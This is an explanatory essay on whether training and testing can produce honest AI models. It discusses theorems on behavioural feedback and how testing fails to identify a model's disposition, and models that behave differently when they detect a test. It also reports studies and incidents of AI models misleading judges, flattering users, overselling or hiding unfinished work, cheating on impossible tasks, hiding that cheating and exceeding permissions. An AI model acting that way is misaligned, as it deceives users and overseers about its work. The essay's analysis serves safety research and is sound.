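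What is latent for one observer may be observable for another. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A model may also get more out of the same data than a person. For instance, a drone can use a laser scan to measure its distance from a wall, even if its operator receives the same scan and can't interpret it.

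An agent is *robustly capable* if it adopts the highest-scoring policy under every change in circumstances. For instance, if a robustly capable weather reporter were scored on the actual wind and learned that its gauge was stuck, it would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from its other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator, who marks an answer correct if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They prove one theorem for an evaluator who makes mistakes in training and another for one who doesn't.

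The mistakes matter if they are *learnable*, meaning that the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will think. Suppose the agency's experts slightly overrated reports with tidy graphs. The referee would sometimes score best by answering "supported" about a report it had worked out was unsound. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent trained in this way is dishonest, because it tells the evaluator what the evaluator already thinks. Random mistakes are less harmful, since the agent can't predict them and may still do best by being honest.

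The more surprising theorem concerns feedback that is perfect throughout training. Its proof runs as follows:

1. Take two scoring rules. One gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, given the information available to the agent. The other gives a point for the answer that the evaluator believes.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so any policy that is best under one rule is also best under the other. No score obtained in training can separate them.
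3. The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training. In that situation the two rules reward different answers.
4. Now imagine an agent that is perfect at matching the evaluator everywhere. In training it also gets full marks for truth.
5. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents with full marks may therefore produce this one.

Friedl and colleagues state the result more strongly in their abstract, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This leaves out an important condition in the last step, that the strategy is indifferent. They call a strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either of them. The theorem would not apply to a training algorithm that always produced honest agents, because that algorithm would not be indifferent. But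 the developers would still need a reason to think they had such an algorithm, and the training scores couldn't provide one.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty to some extent, because an agent that earns a point for each one does best to give the answer it thinks most probable. For honest answers always to be true, the agent's information must leave only one possible answer, and the agent must be capable enough for its probabilities to be nearly accurate. Once they are off by less than a half, the true answer is the one it thinks most probable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football official who relies on his linesmen to call offsides. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, he will be honest but wrong in the other 1% of cases because his information is bad. If they are always right but he believes that somebody has bribed them, he can be honest but wrong because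 that belief is false. A capable agent with complete information avoids both problems, but the theorem about perfect feedback still applies to it. In training, it would earn the same points for giving the true answer as for giving the answer that its evaluators would call true.

All of these results make the simplifying assumption that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside a problem that Christiano and colleagues regard as central. The results about learnable mistakes and about honesty coinciding with truth, but not the theorem about perfect feedback, also assume that the agent's answer doesn't change anything else its score depends on. A referee would break that assumption if its verdicts led authors to rewrite reports that it later had to grade.

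That theorem rules out only certainty. It is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000, and also with one that never does. It also applies only to what developers can learn from an agent's answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work should look for feedback in the model's internal states.

### What testing can identify

Testing a finished model runs into the same difficulty as training one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats it as a problem of *identifiability*, the statistician's term for whether different values of a hidden quantity would produce different data. The theorem has three assumptions:

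- The tester sees only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on cues that are more common in tests than in ordinary use.
- There are two candidate dispositions that behave alike in every interaction the tester sees and differently somewhere else.

Given these assumptions, any given set of test results is equally likely whichever disposition the model learned, so no method of scoring the results can show which one it learned. Repeating the test doesn't help.

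The third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, and the proof would work without any cues. Santos-Grueiro includes them to show how such a pair of dispositions could come about. One example is an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In each of 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but outside the tests only half the layouts have guardrails. An agent that takes the bridge when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't would pass all 1,000 tests. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the prompt signalled this only implicitly. This experiment shows that ordinary training can be used to create such a model on purpose, but it doesn't measure how often training creates one by accident.

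This theorem is about what an overseer can infer, whereas the theorem about perfect feedback is about what a developer will get. It also comes with a more hopeful result. Let I be the information, in natural units, that everything the model sees carries about whether it is in a test. The probability of any response can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). Suppose the only cue is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real requests. Then I is about 0.005, so no response can be more than about ten percentage points more common in tests than in use.

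This is a good argument for hiding audits among ordinary work. If the agency secretly checked some reports and then slipped them into the referee's queue, and they looked just like the rest, the referee could not behave well only on those. But the reports that worry the agency are a thousand pages long, so the referee can easily tell them from the ones the agency can check. I then reaches its maximum of about 0.69, where the formula's limit on the difference is more than 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out.

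### What a thousand clean verdicts are worth

A clean record can still show that the referee is rarely wrong about checkable reports. The 1,000 reports on which the developer trained the referee don't count, because the developer adjusted the referee until it judged them correctly. Suppose the agency draws 1,000 new checkable reports of the same kind at random, and the referee judges every one correctly. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of a clean run would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make a clean run even less likely. The agency can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the referee is wrong about at most 0.3% of such reports.

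The limit holds only for reports drawn in the same way as those in the audit. If 15% of the thousand-page reports are unsound but convincing, a referee that tracks what convinces experts will be wrong about at least 15% of them, which is fifty times the limit but still consistent with the audit.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other. Suppose the agency starts with even odds that its referee tracks soundness or tracks what convinces experts. Both hypotheses predict a clean record on the audited reports, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, however long the record is. The record does rule out a third possibility, that the referee is bad at the job.

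Disagreement cases can change the odds. A referee that perfectly tracked a known proxy would fail the first such case, so a single test would show which of the two it had learned. In practice the agency has to guess the proxy, and many proxies would also happen to respond to a planted error. Suppose that a referee with a proxy passes each test with probability 0.9, and that a sound referee always passes. The referee with a proxy would then pass twenty independent tests with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Starting from even odds, twenty passes raise the probability that the referee is sound to 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 0.89.

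That figure is easy to overrate:

- Starting from a 10% chance that the referee is sound, the same twenty passes bring it only to about 48%.
- If the agency makes all twenty errors by the same method, a proxy that catches one may well catch them all. In the worst case the twenty passes are worth as much as one, and the probability rises from 50% to about 53%.
- There may be a further proxy that nobody has thought of and that passes every test. If the agency gives it the same starting probability as each of the other two hypotheses, the twenty passes leave the sound disposition at about 47%, and no number of further passes can lift it above 50%.

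Using tests that a proxy is less likely to pass helps more than adding tests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model learned the intended target rather than the proxy. If a proxy would pass each test only half the time, five independent passes would raise that chance to about 97%. If a proxy would pass each test nine times in ten, the agency would need 33 passes to reach the same figure.

### Would training favour the sound disposition anyway?

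We don't have to assume at the outset that the two are equally likely. Miners expect emeralds to be green, and a critic of all these arguments could reply that training also favours some rules over others. Many rules fit any set of labels, but neural networks often do well on examples they haven't seen, so the choice of rule can't be arbitrary. This *inductive bias* might favour honest and accurate judgement.

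The usual argument is that training should produce a direct translator if it favours simpler models. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, including their mistakes, while a direct translator only has to find where the predictor keeps each fact. Christiano and colleagues consider encouraging this outcome by penalising complexity, but their counterexample is a predictor that is very large or represents the world in unfamiliar terms. To find out how many people are in a room from a model of subatomic fields, a translator would have to identify atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies. The human simulator's task would stay the same size, so past some point it would be the simpler of the two. Simplicity can also favour the wrong rule, as with the video-game agents, which learned "go right" instead of the more complex "find the coin". Goodman's point about language applies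 too, because what counts as simple for a network depends on its design and on what it has already learned.

A language model that has read thousands of statistics textbooks and retracted papers probably has something like the concept of a sound study before anyone gives it feedback. Learning to predict what people write also gives it an excellent sense of what experts find convincing. The agency's labels may only need to teach the model to apply its concept of a sound study, which seems to me the best reason for optimism, but they could just as easily teach it to judge studies by what experts find convincing.

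A related hope is that developers can make a model honest while it is still simple, and then need only small changes to keep it honest as it grows. The Alignment Research Center describes this as a common view among machine-learning researchers, but gives a counterexample in which the model acquires a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The honest reporter would then need a whole new translation. Simulating a human might be easier, so the reporter could end up honest about only part of the model's knowledge.

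Experiments could test whether the optimists are right. Researchers would train many models on labels that fit both a target and a proxy, then count how many follow the target on cases where the two give different answers and the researchers know the right one. The proxies should be ones that occur naturally in training data, since an experimenter looking for a misleading proxy can usually find one. The results would be especially encouraging if the share of models following the target held up as the models grew and the test questions became harder than the training questions. Experiments on how training transfers from easy questions to hard ones are a start, and tests that read a model's internal states could provide another kind of evidence.

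Suppose that 80 out of 100 such models were sound. If the agency's referee were typical of the group, the odds that it was sound would start at four to one. Its clean record wouldn't change those odds, but twenty passes on the planted errors would raise the probability of soundness to about 97%. However, the referee may not be typical. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly changed what the agents learned, and the agency doesn't know which details of its own training set might matter as much.

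## Does current training make models accurate or only convincing?

The agency's experts labelled each report after going back to the data. Commercial assistants also learn from much quicker judgements, such as which of two answers a person prefers after reading both for a minute. Such approval is a proxy for correctness that works well where people notice mistakes, but it also rewards any mistake they prefer to the truth.

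### What happens to the errors that judges miss

Suppose the referee writes a short explanation with each verdict, and a hurried reviewer gives the two together a score out of ten. Half of the answers are plainly wrong and get a 2. Another 40% are right and get a 6. The other 10% are also wrong, but they cite invented evidence and get an 8, because an invented statistic can fit a verdict more neatly than anything in a real report. The developer has the referee write several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

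| Answers written per question | Average rating of the answer kept | Kept answers that are right | Share of remaining errors that cite invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 40% | 17% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 59% | 85% |
| 16 | 7.6 | 19% | nearly 100% |

With four answers, there is a 0.9⁴ = 66% chance that none of them cites invented evidence. Subtracting the 6% chance that all four are plainly wrong leaves about a 59% chance that the chosen answer is right. With sixteen answers, there is about an 81% chance that at least one cites invented evidence, and the reviewer then chooses an answer that does. The reviewer is now more satisfied with the referee than ever, although it is right less than half as often as it was at the start. Reinforcement learning also makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, though it doesn't actually pick the best of sixteen.

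This result depends on the 8. If the reviewer gave right answers and inventions the same rating, and the developer broke ties at random, accuracy would rise to 80% and level off. If right answers rated higher, accuracy would approach 100%. So fallible judges make a model less accurate only if they prefer some kind of wrong answer to the right one and the model learns to give it during training. But even with ties, the reviewer would see nothing wrong with any of the remaining errors. Someone who spot-checked the trained referee in the same hurried way would give it a perfect score while a fifth of its verdicts were wrong.

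### An experiment with hurried judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They chose two tasks for which they could look up the right answer. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

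The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

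They then hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct decisions earned more money. Feedback training had these effects:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
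| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than tossing a coin. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. The trained reading model invented statistics that judges found authoritative, while the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges fell back on their own simple tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them.

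When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The comparison suggests the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Other researchers have often cited the experiment as a natural example of training gone wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They had meant to build on the work, but noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The original code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. In 86–88% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage, so it couldn't have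 recognised the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both of them the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could handle text of that length, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness.

Their rerun was also limited, covering only one of the three settings and using no human judges. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so something besides the missing text had contributed to the original result. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and restricted programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones.

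Wen and colleagues reply in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check long documents either. Withholding it is a reasonable way to represent the unaudited domain, though readers of the original paper had no way to know about it. But their model was missing the passage too. The original experiment therefore tested a model and a judge that both lacked the evidence, and the corrected one tested a model and a judge that both had it. In the agency's case, the referee has read all thousand pages and the reviewer hasn't, and neither group tested that combination on the reading task. The programming experiment comes closest, because the model could usually read the whole problem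 while the reward depended on two easy tests, and it deserves a proper replication.

### Sycophancy

People are also bad at spotting errors in answers they already agree with, so a model trained on their approval can learn *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. There is evidence of this from outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. Their doubts are about training on ratings from paid annotators, who have less of a stake in the answer.

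Newer models look better, at least in their developers' tests. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.7 less sycophantic than its predecessors and competitors, although testers still saw it give in when users pushed back. In a related test, a user or system prompt pressed the model to contradict its own assessment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that it was more honest under this pressure than Opus 4.6 but less firm than Claude Mythos Preview.

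Unlike most tests of judgement, a test for sycophancy doesn't need an answer key. The agency could show the referee a thousand-page report twice, once with a note that the director loves the study and once with a note that she hates it. If the verdict changes, one of the two must be wrong, even if the agency can't tell which. The test can therefore reveal bad judgement on questions nobody has audited, but passing it doesn't show that the referee's judgement is good, because a verdict that stays the same could still be wrong both times.

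### Work that looks finished

By 2026 people were giving models whole projects, which might run for hours and end with a written summary. The person who assigned the project often reads little except the summary. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay that Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, describes what he found when he went back and checked. (Redwood Research works on AI safety.)

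Greenblatt, who mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, writes that they oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published result, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't say so in its report. The skipped parts tended to be difficult and hard to check with a program. Sometimes the report had a section on limitations, but the wording kept readers from realising that the model had not done part of the job.

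Greenblatt also tried using a second copy of the model as a reviewer. This helped in straightforward cases. In harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the first model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than honest ones because they looked better, even though they accomplished less. An agency that hired a second referee to check the first would face the same risk.

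Greenblatt suspects that the models learned this from reinforcement learning on tasks that graders couldn't check properly. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". It resembles the human simulator, the reporter that gives whatever answer people would believe. He doesn't think the models have a coherent plan to deceive anyone, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear, intentional lie. When he asked whether they had carried out all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't.

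This is one researcher's experience, and he warns that he gives models harder and less checkable work than most people do. But it is some of the only evidence from the kind of work the agency cares about, where a result can look good without being good and nobody has prepared an answer key. Greenblatt found the problems by checking far more than a normal user would, so he has shown what models do when checking takes a lot of effort. His findings may not carry over to work that nobody can check, though there is no obvious reason for models to behave better there.

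He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would become much rarer within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. Developers are less able to measure the behaviour on such tasks, and customers are less likely to notice it and complain, so it is less likely to be fixed.

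### Impossible tasks

Testers can look for the same behaviour under controlled conditions by setting an impossible task. Any claim of success is then false, however good the work looks, and an honest model has to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite rates of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5 from such tests, but the two figures measure different things.

Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding problems that had no honest solution. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, gives the same rate for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 37.5% for Mythos Preview. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

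These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if Anthropic made 40 attempts in each condition. If it did, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be luck, but the drop from 45% to 12.5% is thirteen attempts and very probably isn't. That drop suggests that Opus 4.7 can usually tell which solutions count as cheating, and that its default rate reflects its disposition rather than a failure to understand. But instructions don't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview report, gives Opus 4.6's rate on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen as 24.0% with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with a prompt against cheating.

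OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5*, reports a test by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Among Apollo's tests of covert action, GPT-5.5 was deceptive only on this task, the one where it could not deliver what the user had asked for.

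METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can handle, found that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more than any other public model it had tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that Sol extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of the longest task Sol could manage ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, so METR didn't trust any of the figures.

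Impossible tasks exaggerate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, Sol did something that OpenAI judged a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. That rate is low for an assistant whose work somebody reviews, but an agency that sent it thousands of reports a year and reviewed nothing would end up with quite a few made-up results. The true rate may also be higher, because OpenAI could count only the cases it detected.

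GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, seems much better on one measure. After its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model can stay within its permissions and still claim to have finished work it hasn't done, so this result doesn't replace the 29%.

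It is also hard to know how far the improvement extends. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A critic argues in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that the results fit a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which developers train away each failure they find without addressing the underlying tendency. The critic points to outside tests in which Astra still misbehaved. For example, Apollo caught it falsifying data labels in a simulated research task, although only 0.17% of the time. Anthropic's results also improved over the summer. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best scores so far on its automated audit of behaviour.

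All of these rates come from cases that somebody could check, because they knew that the task was impossible or that the model had broken a rule. The rates show that recent models have sometimes tried to appear successful instead of admitting failure when they couldn't succeed. They can't show how often a model does this on a question that it could answer correctly but that nobody can check.

### Training for honesty

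If training can teach models to oversell, it might also teach them to be honest, and that honesty might carry over to questions outside the audited domain. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They collected five situations in which models often lied, counting a statement as a lie if the model making it believed it was false.

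Two of them used the ordinary commercial version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. One gave it a role that encouraged lying. The other used multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly when asked neutrally, but incorrectly when the user announced a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's Wi-Fi password. The remaining three used specially trained models. One concealed a goal, another obeyed instructions written in a cipher and denied knowing about them, and the third did badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password.

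The researchers ruled out any technique that used labelled examples from the five situations or any other knowledge of them, so techniques could train only on unrelated data. This makes the experiment a fair imitation of the unaudited domain, where the agency also has no labels to train on.

The best method was to train the model to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged it to deceive. This raised average honesty across the five situations from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. More elaborate methods, including some that directly altered the model's internal activity, did worse. Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own statements were true. Given one lie and one truthful statement, a model picked out the lie about 82% of the time, and honesty training raised this to 88%.

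So honesty can spread from one kind of question to another without anyone checking the second kind. This is the most encouraging result here for the agency, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest after all the training and prompting. The researchers had also picked situations in which models lied, so neither 27% nor 65% is a reliable guide to ordinary use. And it isn't always clear that the wrong answers were lies. When the researchers had the mathematics model continue the conversation in the role of the user, it reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, which suggests that it could recognise them as wrong. But it also reported errors in 40% of its correct solutions.

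And even an honest referee would approve the report if it had missed the mistake on page 600.

In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with what OpenAI calls a *confession*, a report on whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating didn't reduce the reward for the main answer. The model often confessed to misconduct that its main answer had hidden, although the training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

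A grader still has to decide whether each confession is honest, which is easiest when the misconduct is easy to detect. With the thousand-page reports, the agency would be hoping that a referee that learned to confess detectable failures would also confess undetectable ones. The agency would at least be asking an easier question, because the referee should have some record of whether it read the appendix, even if it doesn't know whether the report is sound.

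### Why narrow training sometimes spreads

Marks and colleagues (2026) propose the *persona selection model* to explain why training on one kind of behaviour can change others. On this account, a network learns in pretraining to write in the voices of many characters, because many people wrote its training text. Later training picks out and refines one character, the assistant, and each example acts as evidence about what the assistant is like. If the assistant tells the truth when a prompt invites it to deceive, it is probably an honest character, and honest characters tell the truth about other things too.

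The same mechanism can also produce harmful behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the code was the same but the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class, which made the assistant a teacher's helper rather than a saboteur.

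On this account, a model rewarded for persuasive but wrong answers might become dishonest in general. Two researchers tested this in July 2026. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, 400 blog posts by writers whose gender they knew, and told it to reason carefully about each writer's gender and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time, often after fluent arguments. They then trained one copy of the model on its wrong answers and another on its right ones, and tested both on unrelated subjects, including topics that are politically censored in China.

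The training changed the behaviour of both copies in almost the same way, so the falsehoods seem to have made little difference. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, gave a similar result. The researchers then selected 34 persuasive but wrong answers, for posts where a reading of the model's internal activity recovered the author's true gender 74% of the time. A model trained on these answers was slightly more dishonest about the censored topics, but no worse on a standard test of lying under pressure.

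A supporter of the persona account could reply that giving a user sabotaged code without a warning shows something about character, while a wrong guess about a blogger doesn't. That would also explain why the effects of Wang and colleagues' training spread, since their examples were openly about honesty. But the July researchers tested this by telling the model in the prompt that it was playing a deceiver who knew the truth, and the effects had no consistent direction. Their training runs were short and used one kind of question, so rewarding deception for longer might still have broader effects.

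If transfer were weak, the agency would have one less worry, because a referee that had learned a few persuasive mistakes from its hurried reviewers probably wouldn't start lying about unrelated matters. But the referee would also be harder to catch, because its honest answers elsewhere wouldn't show that it had learned to be convincing instead of right on some reports.

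## How far does training on checkable questions carry to harder ones?

The agency trained its referee on reports that experts could check, and hopes the skill will carry over to reports that nobody can. Researchers have simulated this situation in three ways. Some train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, some train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones, and some use no labels and search for answers that the model rates as consistent with one another. In each case the researchers know the right answers but keep them out of the training so they can score the results.

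### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

A person who oversees a model more capable than they are will sometimes label its answers wrongly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this at OpenAI by putting a weak model in the person's place:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy, the *weak performance*.
2. The small model labelled a fresh set of questions, mistakes included. They trained a large model, the *student*, on those labels.
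3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. This is the *strong ceiling*.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 72%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so its PGR would be zero.

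Even at 72%, the student may have picked up many of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose it is right on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right. Those questions account for 54 of its 72 percentage points, so the other 18 must come from the 40% of questions the supervisor gets wrong. The student is then right on only 45% of those, and if they are yes-or-no questions, it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on the other 55%.

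Each of those errors is a disagreement case, where the target is the truth, the proxy is what the supervisor would answer, and training rewards the proxy. This favours the truth less than the agency's training did, in which every label was correct. A student that still beats its supervisor can't have learned only to imitate it.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors, though it could pass 40% when the two models were closer in size. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers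 people would prefer, the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This result is the most worrying, because developers train assistants with reward models that make the same kind of prediction.

Some simple changes helped, though none worked on every task. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagreed, raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. In chess, it helped to have a small model train a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one still. On the preference task, first training the student on the answers without their ratings added about 10 to 20 points.

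When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar view by proving that the main limits come from the quality of the weak model and from the strong model overfitting the weak model's labels. It also proves that, for some kinds of numerical prediction and under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree. This result is attractive because people can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, though they would still need to know that the assumptions held.

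Burns and colleagues give two reasons to think that the experiments overstate how well the method works. First, large models seem to have trouble copying a small model's errors, and the larger students copied fewer of them. Human errors may be much easier to copy, because language models are pretrained to predict what people write. Second, the pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, with good answers, but it won't contain examples of judgements beyond human ability. As a partial check on the second problem, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a newer image model pretrained without classification labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet, so answers in the pretraining data don't fully explain why students outperform their supervisors.

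### From easy questions to hard ones

The agency's labels are correct but cover only the reports that experts can assess. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using four sets of questions that ranged from third-grade science to university physics. They sorted the questions into easy and hard by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and several other measures. These measures agreed surprisingly little with one another.

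They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions when it was given easy examples, hard examples or none. Their measure, the *supervision gap recovered*, is (easy − none) / (hard − none). It resembles PGR but uses the large model's accuracy without examples as the baseline, which makes it stricter when that model already beats the weak one. In the example above, suppose the large model would have scored 70% with no training. The student's 72% then recovers 2 of the 10 available points, or 20%, compared with a PGR of 60%.

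The results were good even by this stricter standard. Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, sometimes from as few as ten examples in its prompt. On university science questions, high-school examples worked about as well as university ones. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%, so the benefit shrank slowly as the examples got easier.

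Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy questions gave equal or better accuracy on the hard questions. An agency with a few doubtful labels for its longest reports might do well to leave those labels out of training.

Ten examples of school science can't have taught the model university physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, perhaps by getting it to answer according to what is true. If so, the method could help only a referee that can already find the mistake on page 600 but wouldn't otherwise report it. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

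*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a related experiment that used the easy labels to train an evaluator. People marked the steps of solutions to mathematics problems at levels 1 to 3 of a five-level scale, and a reward model trained on those marks then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. A model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem in a standard set of 500, and the solution the evaluator picked was right 52.5% of the time. A smaller model trained by reinforcement learning on the evaluator's scores reached 34.0%. Current models score far higher, but the result is relevant to the agency's referee, which is also an evaluator, because training on easy work allowed this one to give useful guidance on harder work. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a false step in algebra is the same sort of mistake at level 5 as at level 1. A thousand-page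 analysis can go wrong in ways that a short report can't.

### Looking for answers that fit together

*Unsupervised elicitation* does without labels. It relies on the fact that true answers have to be consistent, so that a claim and its denial can't both be right. Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2022, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It works on a model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its next word:

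1. Turn each claim into two prompts, one that answers the question "Is this true?" with "Yes" and one that answers it with "No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This should remove the trace of the word itself.
4. Look for a direction in the activations that turns each pair into two probabilities, p for the "Yes" version and q for the "No" version, and makes (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)² as small as possible on average.

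The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 for a claim and 0.1 for its denial score 0.01, which is very good. Probabilities of 0.5 for both are consistent but undecided, and score 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 for both amount to accepting the claim and its denial, and score 1.45.

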